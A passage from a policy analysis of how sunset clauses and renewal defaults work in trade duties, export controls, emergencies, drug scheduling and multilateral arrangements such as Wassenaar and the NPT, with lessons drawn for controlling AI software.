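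The change made a large difference on average. Using revocations by a panel of countries from 1979 to 2005, de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur (2007), in *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, estimated that the chance of a government revoking a duty at five years rose to 45%, from between 0 and 2%. But governments may have been growing more willing to drop duties anyway. The three economists compared duties that the agreement covered with duties it did not, and found that countries had complied at least partly by choice. Much of the increase also came from small and new users of these duties, so an agency with a long habit of keeping controls may change less than the average suggests.

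Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi (2021), in *Global value chains and the removal of trade protection*, studied the 2,585 cases in which a duty was due to end in ten large economies between 1996 and 2013. Governments removed the duty in 1,295 of them, almost exactly half.

| Importer | Duties due to end | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 164 | 72% |
| European Union | 348 | 67% |
| Argentina | 192 | 67% |
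| India | 329 | 62% |
| Canada | 252 | 57% |
| Brazil | 150 | 45% |
| Mexico | 171 | 42% |
| China | 120 | 38% |
| Turkey | 173 | 36% |
| United States | 686 | 33% |

All ten work under the same WTO rule, so the end date alone can't explain why Australia removed more than twice the share of duties that the United States did. The target country also mattered, since governments removed only a third of the duties on Chinese goods. That low share could reflect politics or a real difference in how Chinese companies set prices.

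Of the 1,844 duties that Bown and colleagues tracked, 567 ended without a review or any decision. Usually the protected industry requests a review, although some authorities can also open one themselves. Supporters of expiry hope for this outcome, since a control ends once nobody values it enough to ask for it to continue.

Letting a measure expire unless someone asks to renew it probably wouldn't work as well for export controls as for anti-dumping duties. The companies that an anti-dumping duty protects know they benefit and have money at stake, so their silence is good evidence that they no longer need it. An export control mostly protects the public, while the companies it affects would like it to end. If nobody asks to renew one, the most likely reason may be that the responsible office was busy.

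Anti-dumping law also guards against accidental lapses by keeping a duty in force during its review, but this lengthens the term. *How Long are Five Years?* compared the 21 jurisdictions that have each imposed more than 50 duties and found that most count the next term from the end of the review. American officials usually open their review about a month before the fifth anniversary, so most of their decisions come in the sixth year.

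### What happens in an American review

According to *Sunset Reviews*, by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an American duty can continue only if two agencies agree. The Commerce Department must find that dumping or a foreign subsidy would probably continue or return without the duty, and the USITC must find the same about injury to American producers. If no domestic producer responds to the opening notice, Commerce revokes the duty without a full inquiry.

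USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009) combines results up to August 2009 for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties. Duties labelled "older" were already in force when the five-year rule began. The table leaves out undecided cases and a third round of reviews that had barely started.

| | Decided | Revoked, no domestic response | Revoked or terminated later in the process | Kept | Share ended |
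|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older duties, first review | 309 | 76 | 70 | 163 | 47% |
| Older duties, second review | 151 | 26 | 44 | 81 | 46% |
| Newer duties, all reviews | 225 | 27 | 46 | 152 | 32% |

These shares are mostly higher than the 33% that Bown and colleagues found for the United States, perhaps because their data end in 2013 and exclude anti-subsidy duties.

The United States often has duties on one product from several countries, and the Commission reviews those together, so the cases aren't independent. Counted separately, duties were about as likely to end in the second review as in the first. If each group counts once, and counts as ended only when every duty in it ended, the share that ended falls from 49% in the first review to 31% in the second. This fall is what one would expect if the weakest cases ended first. That would also explain why newer duties, which had never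 gone decades without a review, ended less often.

The result depended more on who took part. In 129 cases no domestic producer responded, and all of those duties ended. The Commission usually holds an expedited review when too few importers or foreign producers respond. It did so in another 122 cases, and five of those duties ended (4%). It held full reviews in the other 434 cases, and 155 of those duties ended (36%).

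An expedited review has no hearing and relies mainly on information the Commission already has. It usually takes up to 150 days, compared with 360 for a full review, according to USITC. In a recent expedited review of thermal paper from China, the Commission received one response, from the paper maker Domtar, Packaging Dive reported. The 4% could mean that importers don't contest reviews they expect to lose, or that the Commission keeps whatever nobody opposes. Either explanation would worry a small exporter that cannot afford a lawyer for every renewal.

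Commerce's half of the test rarely ends a control. Up to May 2005, Commerce found in all 255 contested anti-dumping reviews that dumping would continue or return, while the Commission found no likely injury in 61 of them. This is because, under its guidelines, Commerce normally expects more dumping if the dumping has continued, if imports have stopped, or if the dumping has stopped but imports have fallen a lot. An exporter can therefore succeed only by ending the dumping while selling as much as before, but a company that raises its prices normally loses sales. *Department of Commerce Administration of Antidumping Sunset Reviews* (Moore, 2002) called the department's approach mechanistic.

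An export control agency could easily write a test with the same fault. If it treated many licence applications as a sign of dangerous demand and few as a sign that the control was deterring buyers, it would always find a reason to renew.

For its half of the review, the Commission must forecast what would happen if the duties ended. In April 2005 it voted four to two to keep duties on hot-rolled steel from Brazil, Japan and Russia, although American steelmakers had made record profits the year before. Both sides agreed that the industry had recovered. The majority thought 2004 had been an unusually good year and that imports would surge without the duties, while the dissenters thought the industry had changed for good. The Cato Institute took the decision as proof that the test invites bias. That may be true, but any reviewer of a technology control would similarly have to predict what an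 adversary would do once the control ended, and reasonable people would often disagree.

American duties last 12 years on average, compared with about eight across the ten importers. A few last far longer. In May 2026, the USITC completed its sixth review of a pre-1980 duty on steel strand for reinforcing concrete (USITC, 2026). In November it kept duties on steel grating from China after a third review (USITC, 2026).

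Reviews do respond to changed conditions, however. Bown and colleagues relied on the five-year rule, which fixes the date of each decision so that neither companies nor officials can choose when it happens. They measured how much work from the importing country went into the foreign goods. An American duty on foreign cars, for example, also hurts American companies that make parts for those cars. In the four high-income economies, a typical increase in this measure (one standard deviation) made removal 9.3 percentage points more likely, against an average removal rate of 36%. They found no such effect in the six emerging economies.

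VoxEU's *Global value chains have made countries remove some trade protection* says that many American firms "simply no longer wanted the protection". This is good evidence that renewal is not purely routine. But it shows that removals followed companies' interests, not that officials can tell whether a control is still needed.

A mistaken lapse also does less lasting harm with import duties than with technology controls, because a government can put a duty back and imports will fall again. The Cato Institute proposed ending every duty after five years and restoring it within 45 days if imports again threatened injury. A similar promise would do little to protect source code that had already left the country.

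### Two defaults in one export control law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 used both defaults. Foreign policy controls, which served aims such as fighting terrorism, expired after a year unless the executive branch extended them and reported to Congress. National security controls, meant to limit the military strength of adversaries, had no yearly expiry. Because the same department ran both, comparing how often each kind was removed would be a rough test of the effect of an expiry date, though the controls had different purposes and some items were under both.

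The record suggests that the government normally extended controls. It typically extended the existing foreign policy controls as a group in the yearly reports, and Commerce kept writing the reports even when the Act had lapsed. The government did remove some controls. In January 1987, when the yearly controls came up for extension, the Reagan administration dropped its foreign policy controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union.

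The encryption chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) is an example of a yearly justification. The bureau, later BIS, had to address whether the control would work, whether it fitted American foreign policy, how other countries had reacted, what it cost industry and whether officials could enforce it. The Secretary of Commerce found in favour of the control on the main points, although the bureau conceded that more countries could now make strong encryption and that software sent over the internet was hard to detect. One company, BMC Engineering, commented that the control was unenforceable for internet sales because sellers could not verify buyers' identities.

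The bureau handled 1,094 applications to export encryption in the 2000 fiscal year. It approved 842, returned 243 without a decision and denied nine, fewer than 1%. A low denial rate can mean that a control is out of date, or that companies don't apply for sales they know officials will refuse. Information about foreign suppliers would help show which is true, but in 1996 President Clinton had ordered that the Act's provisions on foreign availability would not apply to encryption, on the grounds that exports could do harm even if buyers could get comparable products elsewhere. Officials therefore reviewed the control every year without having to apply the test most likely to show that it was out of date.

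They still loosened the control considerably. From January 2000, companies could sell almost any encryption product to non-government buyers in most countries after a technical review. From October, they could ship most products to any buyer in the EU and eight other countries as soon as they notified the bureau. Licence applications fell by 37% in a year.

The yearly deadline doesn't seem to have caused these changes. The administration announced them in September 1999 and July 2000, after long talks with industry, and made the later ones to match new EU rules. The administration had to defend the control in writing each year, which may have helped companies press their case, but they could also cite a large and growing market.

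Encryption is probably the closest case here to AI software, since it is a dual-use product that anyone can copy and send abroad. If it is a fair guide, a yearly renewal will leave the control in place, while officials change how strict it is for reasons unrelated to the renewal. But this is one product in one period, and companies had unusually strong reasons to fight the control.

### National emergencies

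An American national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress in the 90 days before that date. Most emergencies now exist to support economic sanctions. By 2024, presidents had declared about 80 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and about 40 were still in effect. President Trump declared at least half a dozen more in 2025.

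The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year, on the grounds that relations are still not normal and the two countries have not finished carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. The emergency declared after the September 11 attacks has also lasted more than two decades. Another, which kept export controls in force when the 1979 Act lapsed in 2001, continued for years after Congress replaced that Act in 2018.

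About half of the emergencies have ended, usually because a president issued an order ending them once policy towards a country changed, as with Zimbabwe in 2024. Presidents could have done that without an expiry date. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023. The Act also requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for about four decades neither house held a vote.

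The president can renew an emergency alone by issuing a short notice, without having to show that the emergency still exists. If the president let the date pass, sanctions that depend on the emergency could lose their legal basis overnight. Few emergencies are likely to lapse under those conditions.

Long-running emergencies are weaker evidence of outdated controls than their age suggests, because officials keep changing which people and companies the sanctions cover. The Iran emergency, for example, now supports measures that have little to do with hostages. Still, if the official who runs a control can renew it by announcing that it continues, an end date adds little beyond a yearly task.

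### Temporary drug scheduling

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a new drug into Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drugs, for two years if it finds an imminent danger to public safety. It can add one more year while it works on a permanent listing. Before listing the drug permanently, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, and it cannot list the drug if the department recommends against control.

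The DEA has made many, but not all, of these temporary listings permanent. In 2002 it temporarily listed two stimulants, BZP and TFMPP, which people were taking as substitutes for ecstasy. It made the BZP listing permanent in 2004, but the TFMPP listing lapsed. This resembles the biosensor case, though BIS was freer to carry on without the other body's support.

The best-known temporary listing went differently. In February 2018 the DEA put a class of fentanyl-related substances into Schedule I. Traffickers kept altering the fentanyl molecule to get around listings of individual drugs, so the DEA defined the class by chemical structure. The order thus also covered substances nobody had yet made or tested.

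Congress itself extended the control at least eight times beyond the original two years, sometimes for only a few weeks and often in a budget law, and made it permanent in July 2025. By then the control had been temporary for more than seven years, although the ordinary maximum is three.

Government scientists found that at least one substance in the class blocked the effects of opioids, much as the overdose treatment naloxone does. The class was therefore too broad in places, but legislators could extend the control without anyone reviewing each substance. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 Americans in 2022. Few legislators would have wanted to explain letting any part of the control lapse, and many thought it was still needed.

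This case is a better guide to new technologies than the import duties are. The DEA had to act before it knew much about the substances, and its definition covered future variants, as a limit based on training compute covers future AI models. The repeated extensions suggest that legislators will renew controls on an entire broad class when one member is very dangerous. A drafter who wants controls on the harmless members to expire would probably have to require a separate decision on each.

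### Temporary changes to the Munitions List

The State Department can temporarily modify its weapons list, the US Munitions List. Some aircraft parts are on the list because they were designed for particular advanced American aircraft, and a part can lose that status if a company later uses it in an aircraft outside that group. In December 2023 the department issued a temporary change to keep parts on the list even if they were used in the KF-21, a new South Korean fighter. It extended the change once, about a week before the first anniversary.

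A rule in the Federal Register (2025) then replaced the temporary change with an indefinite one, effective September 15, 2025. The new rule extends the control beyond the KF-21 to any foreign military aircraft that is either in development or entered production after 2023, and that has at least one of several advanced features, such as a certain type of radar for aiming weapons.

Another temporary change has lasted much longer. In July 2015 the department reworded an entry on intelligence equipment because exporters might have read the existing text as excluding certain intelligence analysis software. The change was originally set to last about six months. The department has extended it at least five times, including a five-year extension in 2021 that runs to August 30, 2026. When an agency can choose a new term at each renewal, the original term can have almost no effect on how long a control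 lasts.

Both changes kept items on the list that officials believed already belonged there, so neither was a new control in the usual sense and, as one would expect, neither simply lapsed. They are better evidence of how agencies use temporary rules to fix their own wording than of how they treat an unfamiliar technology.

The same 2025 rule also loosened a control that had no end date. The department decided that certain antennas that resist jamming no longer gave a critical military advantage, partly because civilian users were adopting them to protect GPS signals. It narrowed one entry from antennas that can switch beams within 50 milliseconds to those that can do so within one. The law requires periodic reviews of the list, and in this case a review was enough to loosen the control without an expiry date.

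### Why officials renew

A high renewal rate doesn't show that an end date has failed. Officials may renew a control because it is still warranted, because renewing it takes little work, or because nobody wants the blame if it lapses. The cases contain some evidence for all three reasons, and a single renewal often fits more than one.

To find out whether renewed controls were warranted, researchers would need to look at what happened when similar controls ended. They could use the Commission's split votes to compare industries that narrowly lost their duties with industries that narrowly kept them. If both groups did about equally well afterwards, the duties that survived were probably not needed. For export controls, it would be most useful to know whether foreign companies were selling the item at the time of each renewal. If officials renewed controls just as often when buyers could easily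 get the item elsewhere, those renewals would be hard to defend unless officials could show that the controls still delayed some dangerous buyers.

The effect of easy renewal is simpler to test in principle, because agencies sometimes change their procedures. If an agency started to require a hearing for every renewal and its renewal rate then fell sharply, many earlier renewals had probably depended on the process being easy. The gap between 4% and 36% in American duty reviews is consistent with such an effect, but it could also arise because importers choose which cases to fight and presumably pick the ones they think they can win. For a fair comparison, the Commission would have to give full reviews to a random sample of unopposed cases.

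Fear of blame is the hardest reason for renewal to measure, because nobody records it. If it matters, renewals should be more common just before elections or soon after an attack. It should also matter less when a control can end without anyone's signature. The 129 American duties that ended because no producer responded are consistent with that prediction, but equally consistent with the duties no longer being needed.

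For national emergencies, easy renewal and fear of a lapse seem enough to explain the pattern, because the procedure requires no evidence. For the fentanyl class, the danger was real and the politics also favored keeping the control, so we can't tell from the votes how much each mattered. The import duties are the only case where the numbers clearly rule out an explanation. Officials ended more than a third of the duties that went to a full review, so they were not renewing everything as a matter of routine.

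Agencies could collect most of the missing evidence with little effort. At each renewal, an agency could publish how many licences it granted and refused, whether it found a foreign supplier, and who asked for the control to continue. People outside the government could see how rarely the bureau refused an encryption export only because the encryption report included the licence figures.

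## Who must agree to renew, and what deadlock does

A US president can renew a national emergency alone, but renewal is much harder when several governments must agree. If every government must consent, the default determines whether a single state can keep an indefinite listing in force by blocking its removal or end an expiring one by blocking its renewal.

### Five states and one control

Suppose five states share a control and vote on it once a year. If the control persists by default, they vote on whether to remove it, and if it expires by default, they vote on whether to renew it. A two-thirds rule requires four of the five votes.

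| Voting rule | Votes needed to pass a motion | Supporters needed to keep the control, default persistence | Supporters needed to keep the control, default expiry | When the default decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | 5 | With 1 to 4 supporters |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 2 | 4 | With 2 or 3 supporters |
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 | 3 | Never, if all five vote |

If a motion needs q votes out of n, a control needs n − q + 1 supporters to survive when it persists by default, and q when it expires by default. The default matters more as the required majority rises. Under a simple majority, it matters only when a state abstains or is absent. For example, if a motion needs three of five votes, one state is absent and the others split two against two, no motion passes and the default applies.

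Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of five states independently has an 80% chance of supporting the control, they renew it 33% of the time under unanimity, 74% under a two-thirds rule and 94% under a simple majority. With 33 states, unanimous renewal would succeed only about half the time even if each state were 98% likely to agree. Real governments talk to each other and trade favours, so their votes aren't independent and these figures are probably too low. But the trading is also a drawback of unanimity, because a state that doesn't mind the control can threaten to block renewal to get something else.

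### What an inherited default does to bargaining

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model players who must agree to change a policy. Each agreement becomes the next default, and events keep shifting what each player wants. They find that players with quite similar preferences can behave as if their preferences were far apart, and that very patient players may end up in complete gridlock.

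An invented example shows why. States A and B must both agree to any change in a control, and A worries more about misuse than B does. This year the control is useless and leaves each of them worse off by 1. Next year there is an even chance that they will disagree, in which case A would gain 6 from the control and B would lose 6. Otherwise they will want the same thing, and the default won't matter.

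If the control persists by default, removing it now would benefit A by 1. But B will refuse to bring it back if the two disagree next year, which gives A an expected loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3. So A vetoes the removal of a control that both states think is useless. Conversely, if there were no control yet, B would refuse one that would benefit each state by 1 this year, because B expects to lose 3 from being unable to remove it later.

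If every control lapses after a year whatever the states do, this year's vote has no effect on next year's default, so A can let a useless control go and B can accept a useful one. Dziuda and Loeper show that, under fairly mild conditions, fixing the default with an automatic sunset provision makes the players better off overall, though not each of them individually. In the example, persistence leaves the two states worse off by 2 in total but A better off by 2, so A would resist adding an end date.

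The model omits two things that matter for technology controls. Its players always decide on time, so no control lapses by accident, and it includes only the players' welfare, not that of other people whom a misused technology might harm.

Other work in the same tradition is more favourable to persistence. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) compares public programmes that continue until someone changes them with programmes that need new money each period. Programmes that continue lead to more spending on public goods. Both parties can also expect to be better off under them if the parties are patient, don't disagree too much and often swap power, partly because a lasting programme protects whoever is out of office. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and Zápal, 2017) finds that neither form is usually efficient alone,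 but that adding flexibility, including sunset provisions, can solve the problem. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect deadlock in bargaining over indefinite controls, but it doesn't provide a general case for expiry.

### The 64-bit limit on encryption

The clearest real case began in Vienna in December 1998. Wassenaar then had 33 members, and its rules let them export encryption software of any strength if it was mass-market, the kind shops sell to anyone. The United States regarded this as a loophole and wanted a limit based on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 64-bit key by trial takes 256 times as long as finding a 56-bit one.

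The members agreed to lift controls on all encryption with keys of 56 bits or fewer. For mass-market products the limit was 64 bits, above which they would need a licence. The deal loosened the rules for mass-market hardware, which the software exemption had not covered, and tightened them for mass-market software.

The 64-bit limit on software also had an end date. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes*, attached to the 1998 list, made it valid until December 3, 2000, and required the "unanimous consent of participating countries" for renewal. Governments described this differently at home. The American press statement, published in the USIS Washington File as *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), celebrated the closing of the loophole and did not mention the two-year term. The German economics ministry stressed that the limit would lapse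 without general agreement, and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for products that let authorities recover the key. Kuner, the lawyer who translated the ministry's statement, took "certain states" to mean the United States (*German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, 1998).

The end date was probably one of the concessions needed to reach agreement, as we would expect from the theory, though this isn't in either statement. Some members were clearly reluctant. A Danish reservation delayed the limit's adoption in EU law until March 1999, according to the Danish business ministry's memos in *Forslag til Rådets forordning (EF) nr. 1334/2000* (Erhvervsministeriet, 2001).

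The limit was weak from the start. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, estimated in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* that a company or criminal group could crack a 64-bit cipher in under a day for about $2,500 each time, after a modest initial investment. The Board expected the cost to fall.

### What happened in December 2000

By the autumn of 2000, opponents of the 64-bit limit needed only one vote. Denmark entered expert talks in September saying it could not support any control without a clear, documented justification. The compromise that emerged would lift the limit for mass-market hardware as well as software, but keep controls on custom-made products above 56 bits. The Danish ministry reported in November that all members would probably accept it.

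The plenary met in Bratislava on November 30 and December 1, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) records that members deleted both the paragraph setting the 64-bit limit and the note giving its end date. Members removed the limit by agreement two days before it would have expired, so it did not strictly lapse.

The end date covered only software. If the members had done nothing, the limit on mass-market hardware would have stayed, and any single state could have blocked its removal. By agreeing to drop it, the states that wanted limits gave up more than the default required. They may have thought it pointless to control a device when anyone could export a program that did the same job. The United States also had much less reason to fight for the limit after it loosened its own encryption controls in January 2000.

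The end date's effect is hard to judge. The same plenary raised the main performance limit for computers more than fourfold, even though that limit had no end date, so members were already inclined to liberalise. But removing an indefinite 64-bit limit would have required all 33 states to agree. With the end date, the limit would lapse unless the states that wanted to keep it could persuade Denmark.

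In 1998 members had also promised to review the 56-bit threshold by the same date, December 3, 2000, but the promise did not say that the threshold would end if they failed to agree. At Bratislava they deleted the promise and kept the threshold. About 25 years later, it still appears in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, a part of Hong Kong's control list last revised in July 2025, where the old 64-bit paragraph is marked "Deleted". The default does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the two rules served different purposes and Danish industry saw good reason to control custom products.

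Few people noticed the change at first. The plenary's public statement mentions "a number of control list amendments" but not encryption (reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Agreement Meeting* (2000)). Two months later a subscriber to a cryptography mailing list found the deletion on Wassenaar's website and asked, "Should we be celebrating? Publicising?" (Sandy Harris's *Re: Wassenaar question* (2001)).

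### When national law caught up

Exporters then had to wait for each member to change its own law.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 3, 1998 | Wassenaar members agree on the 64-bit limit |
| March 9, 1999 | The EU adopts it |
| December 1, 2000 | Members delete it |
| March 12, 2001 | The deletion takes effect in the EU |
| June 6, 2002 | The United States carries out the change |

*Council Regulation (EC) No 458/2001* (Council of the European Union, 2001) said that members should make such changes "within a reasonable time scale", and it took a little over three months. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (2001) updated its regulations on April 2 to refer to the new EU rule.

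The American change took 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) let companies export mass-market products above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence. Exporting to most buyers still required a 30-day review by the bureau first, although Wassenaar no longer required any such check. Because American companies could already use a licence exception, the delay hurt them less than its length would suggest.

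An end date in an international agreement is therefore only as effective as the national law that carries it out. If each member had copied the date into its own rules in 1999, those rules would have ended on December 3, 2000 unless someone extended them.

### The other entries that needed unanimous renewal

The Wassenaar Arrangement's other expiring entries show that a unanimity rule does not make expiry almost certain, despite the encryption case. Its *WA-LIST (99) 1* (1999) gave end dates to three more controls, each needing unanimous renewal.

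| Control | End date in the 1999 list | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit limit on mass-market software | December 3, 2000 | Deleted it in December 2000 |
| Certain software for expert systems | November 1, 2000 | Deleted it in December 2000 |
| Machine tools | December 5, 2000 | Extended it twice, then made it indefinite in 2002 |
| Technology for diamond-like carbon coatings | December 1, 2000 | Extended it to December 2001, then to December 2003 |

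Two controls ended and two, on machine tools and coatings, continued, although any one of 33 states could have blocked the renewals. Evidently, each member either wanted to keep those two controls or did not want them removed enough to annoy the others.

In December 2000, members extended the machine tool control for a year "without the possibility for further extension", on condition that their experts looked for better technical criteria, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (00) 1* (2000). A year later they extended it again, to May 31, 2002. They then removed the end date and took machine tools off the list of especially sensitive items, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2002). The ban on further extension may have put some pressure on the experts, but it did not bind the members, because a body that adopts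 such a ban by consensus can also lift it by consensus.

The 2002 summary also shows members adding new end dates. A control on encryption techniques in ultra-wideband radio, which sends signals over a very broad range of frequencies, was set to expire in December 2003. Hong Kong's current list still has a similar entry, so this control too seems to have lasted.

### Two laws that Congress let lapse

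To renew a federal statute in the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it. If the bill fails at any stage, the default stays in place.

The Export Administration Act lapsed this way on August 20, 2001, when a short renewal ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* had noted the renewal that January. Three days before the lapse, President George W. Bush signed an emergency order that kept the regulations in force for 17 years, until Congress replaced the Act in August 2018.

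Exporters hardly noticed, because the rules were the same on August 21 as on August 20. The rules' legal basis was more awkward. In April 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security still said that it carried out the expired Act "as appropriate and to the extent permitted by law". It also had to keep the regulations' legal citations current. *Updated Statements of Legal Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*, a 2016 rule in the Federal Register, amended 23 parts of the regulations solely to cite that year's emergency notice.

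The emergency order prevented a serious accidental lapse, but it probably also helps explain why Congress took so long. An end date pushes people to compromise because they fear what follows it. Here the existing system continued under the same agency, so a legislator who disliked a proposed new law risked little by blocking it.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had no such backup when their authority lapsed on July 28, 2023. Congress had created the programme in 2006 to make high-risk plants protect chemicals that terrorists could steal or release, and had renewed it several times. The House voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it for two years. In the Senate, supporters tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

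The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could then no longer inspect plants, require them to report their chemicals or enforce their security plans. It also stopped checking the names of people with access to the chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme had covered about 3,200 plants. CISA had been making roughly 160 inspections a month, and said more than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap.

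Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme. Nearly 4,000 inspections would have taken place in that time at the old rate. CISA could offer plants voluntary help, and many companies presumably kept the guards and fences they had paid for. A plant that began storing dangerous chemicals after the lapse had no duty to tell CISA.

The Senate could have overridden Paul by using its ordinary procedure, which takes several days of floor time and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes. With the deadline days away and the calendar crowded, supporters relied instead on unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. A shortage of time can therefore give one opponent a veto they would not have under the ordinary procedure. A drafter should work out how many people it would take to block a renewal in the last week before the end date, as well as how many must approve it by law.

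### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The states that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s disagreed about how long it should last. Under the treaty, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that already had them promise to pursue disarmament. Several non-nuclear states didn't want to give up nuclear weapons permanently without seeing whether the nuclear states kept their promise. As a compromise, Article X provided for a conference to decide how long to extend the treaty, 25 years after it took effect in 1970.

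The conference had to choose between extending the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all 178 parties, not just of those voting, which meant 90 votes. Ending the treaty at once was not among the options, though the text did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995, supporters of extending it indefinitely were already close to the majority they needed, and more than 100 states eventually sponsored a Canadian proposal to do so. Indonesia and others proposed rolling 25-year periods instead. The supporters could probably have won a vote, but they negotiated because an extension that dozens of members had publicly opposed would have weakened the treaty.

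In return for an indefinite treaty, the other states got three things:

- **A stronger review process**, with preparatory meetings in most years between the conferences held every five years.
- **A set of principles and objectives**, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on a ban on producing material for weapons, and continued efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals.
- **A resolution on the Middle East**, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, calling for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab states had pressed for this because Israel was outside the treaty.

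On May 11 the conference adopted the package without a vote, recording that a majority for indefinite extension existed.

If the decision had required unanimity, one state could have demanded almost anything in return for its consent. Because a majority was enough, the opponents could bargain only over how united the result would look, and they got promises rather than binding commitments. States negotiated a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no ban on producing weapons material and no Middle Eastern zone. The dispute over the zone contributed to the failure of the 2015 review conference.

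Non-nuclear states had strong leverage only once, when the nuclear powers needed their decision on extending the treaty. Renewing it for successive 25-year periods would have restored that leverage each time, at the risk that one of those decisions went wrong. Making the treaty indefinite was probably right, because its collapse might lead several countries to build nuclear weapons, which makes L in the cost model enormous. But a drafter who gives up a renewal date in return for promises should ask for them to be kept first, or make removal of the date depend on their being kept.

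### Drafting for deadlock

Drafters can do a lot in advance to manage deadlock, starting with the majority required for renewal. If losing a needed control would be much worse than keeping a needless one, renewal should be easy, so a simple majority makes sense. If keeping a needless control would do more damage, a higher threshold makes sense. Drafters should also specify whether the majority is of all members or only of those voting, because counting all members gives every absence the effect of a vote against renewal.

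States in a consensus body will usually refuse to let a majority bind them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties accepted majority rule, perhaps because any of them could leave on three months' notice. A weaker version would let a majority renew a control only for the states that vote for it. That keeps most of the control in force, but a single supplier outside it may make it useless.

A fallback body can act when the main one is deadlocked. The president did this in 2001, and the arrangement lasted 17 years, which is a good argument for limiting the role. If the fallback body can extend a control only once, for six months, negotiators get more time, but not enough to neglect the problem. The fallback body should also need fewer people to agree than the main body does, or the same opponent will block renewal again.

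Members can sometimes agree in advance on a fallback text, rather than a fallback body, in case they deadlock. In December 2000, Wassenaar members loosened controls on certain radio equipment for a year and specified that the December 1998 exemptions would return unless there was consensus to renew the change. They therefore knew what deadlock would bring, and they had all accepted those terms before. They later dropped the end date and kept the looser rule.

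A deadlocked meeting is different from a meeting that never takes place. In the first, members have considered the control and failed to agree, and the default should apply. In the second, nobody has considered anything, as when the pandemic cost Wassenaar some of its meetings during the AI software listing. A short automatic extension suits only the second case, and a clause for it might work like this:

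1. The control ends 30 days after the date of the scheduled annual meeting unless members renew it.
2. If the meeting does not take place, the secretariat holds a written vote within those 30 days, under the same majority.
3. If the written vote cannot be completed either, the control continues until 30 days after the next meeting, but for no more than six months.
4. The extension applies once in each term.

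The written vote is realistic, since Wassenaar members approved list changes that way in May 2002. The six-month cap stops a state that favors the control from prolonging it indefinitely by skipping meetings. An emergency could outlast the cap, but if members cannot complete a written vote in seven months, they probably no longer want the control.

Putting the end date just after the meeting also avoids a mistake Wassenaar made with the expert systems control, whose term ended on November 1, a month before the plenary. The coating technology control had the same problem in 1999, but its later end dates all fell in December.

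## Designs that combine expiry and persistence

In 2000, Wassenaar members loosened their radio controls for a year. If they had then deadlocked on what to do next, the older terms would have returned. Other drafters have also written controls so that one part ends on a set date while the rest continues. The part that ends can be an exemption from the control, officials' justification for it, its level of strictness or a suspension of it.

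### Permanent lists with temporary exemptions

The Stockholm Convention is a treaty that bans or restricts chemicals that break down very slowly and build up in living things. A chemical stays listed indefinitely, but its listing may allow exemptions for particular uses, and countries that need one can register for it. Under Article 4, reproduced in the Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, these registrations end five years after the treaty takes effect for that chemical. The parties can extend a registration by up to five years at a time, and the article doesn't limit the number of extensions.

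A government that wants an extension has to start early:

1. It sends the treaty's secretariat a report explaining why it still needs the exemption. The report is due at least 12 months before the last meeting of the parties that falls before the end date.
2. The secretariat circulates the report, and other countries and observers can send information until six months before the meeting.
3. The secretariat reviews the evidence, including whether alternatives exist, and circulates its own report at least three months before the meeting.
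4. The parties decide. If they don't agree to an extension, the exemption ends on its date.

South Korea used this process to keep using firefighting foam that contains PFOA, a "forever chemical". Its exemption ran until June 2, 2026, but the last meeting before then opened in April 2025, so it had to apply more than two years before the end date. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), many countries had reservations about continued use and the precedent an extension would set. They still agreed within days to a four-year extension, which also covered foam containing a related chemical, PFOS. One successful request is too few to show how readily the parties renew exemptions.

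The main advantage of this design is that people who want the exemption have to ask for it. As with import duties, not asking is a good sign that they no longer need it. Once no country is registered for a type of exemption, the treaty also bars any new registrations for it. The parties noted several such cases in the Stockholm Convention's *Exemptions* (2025).

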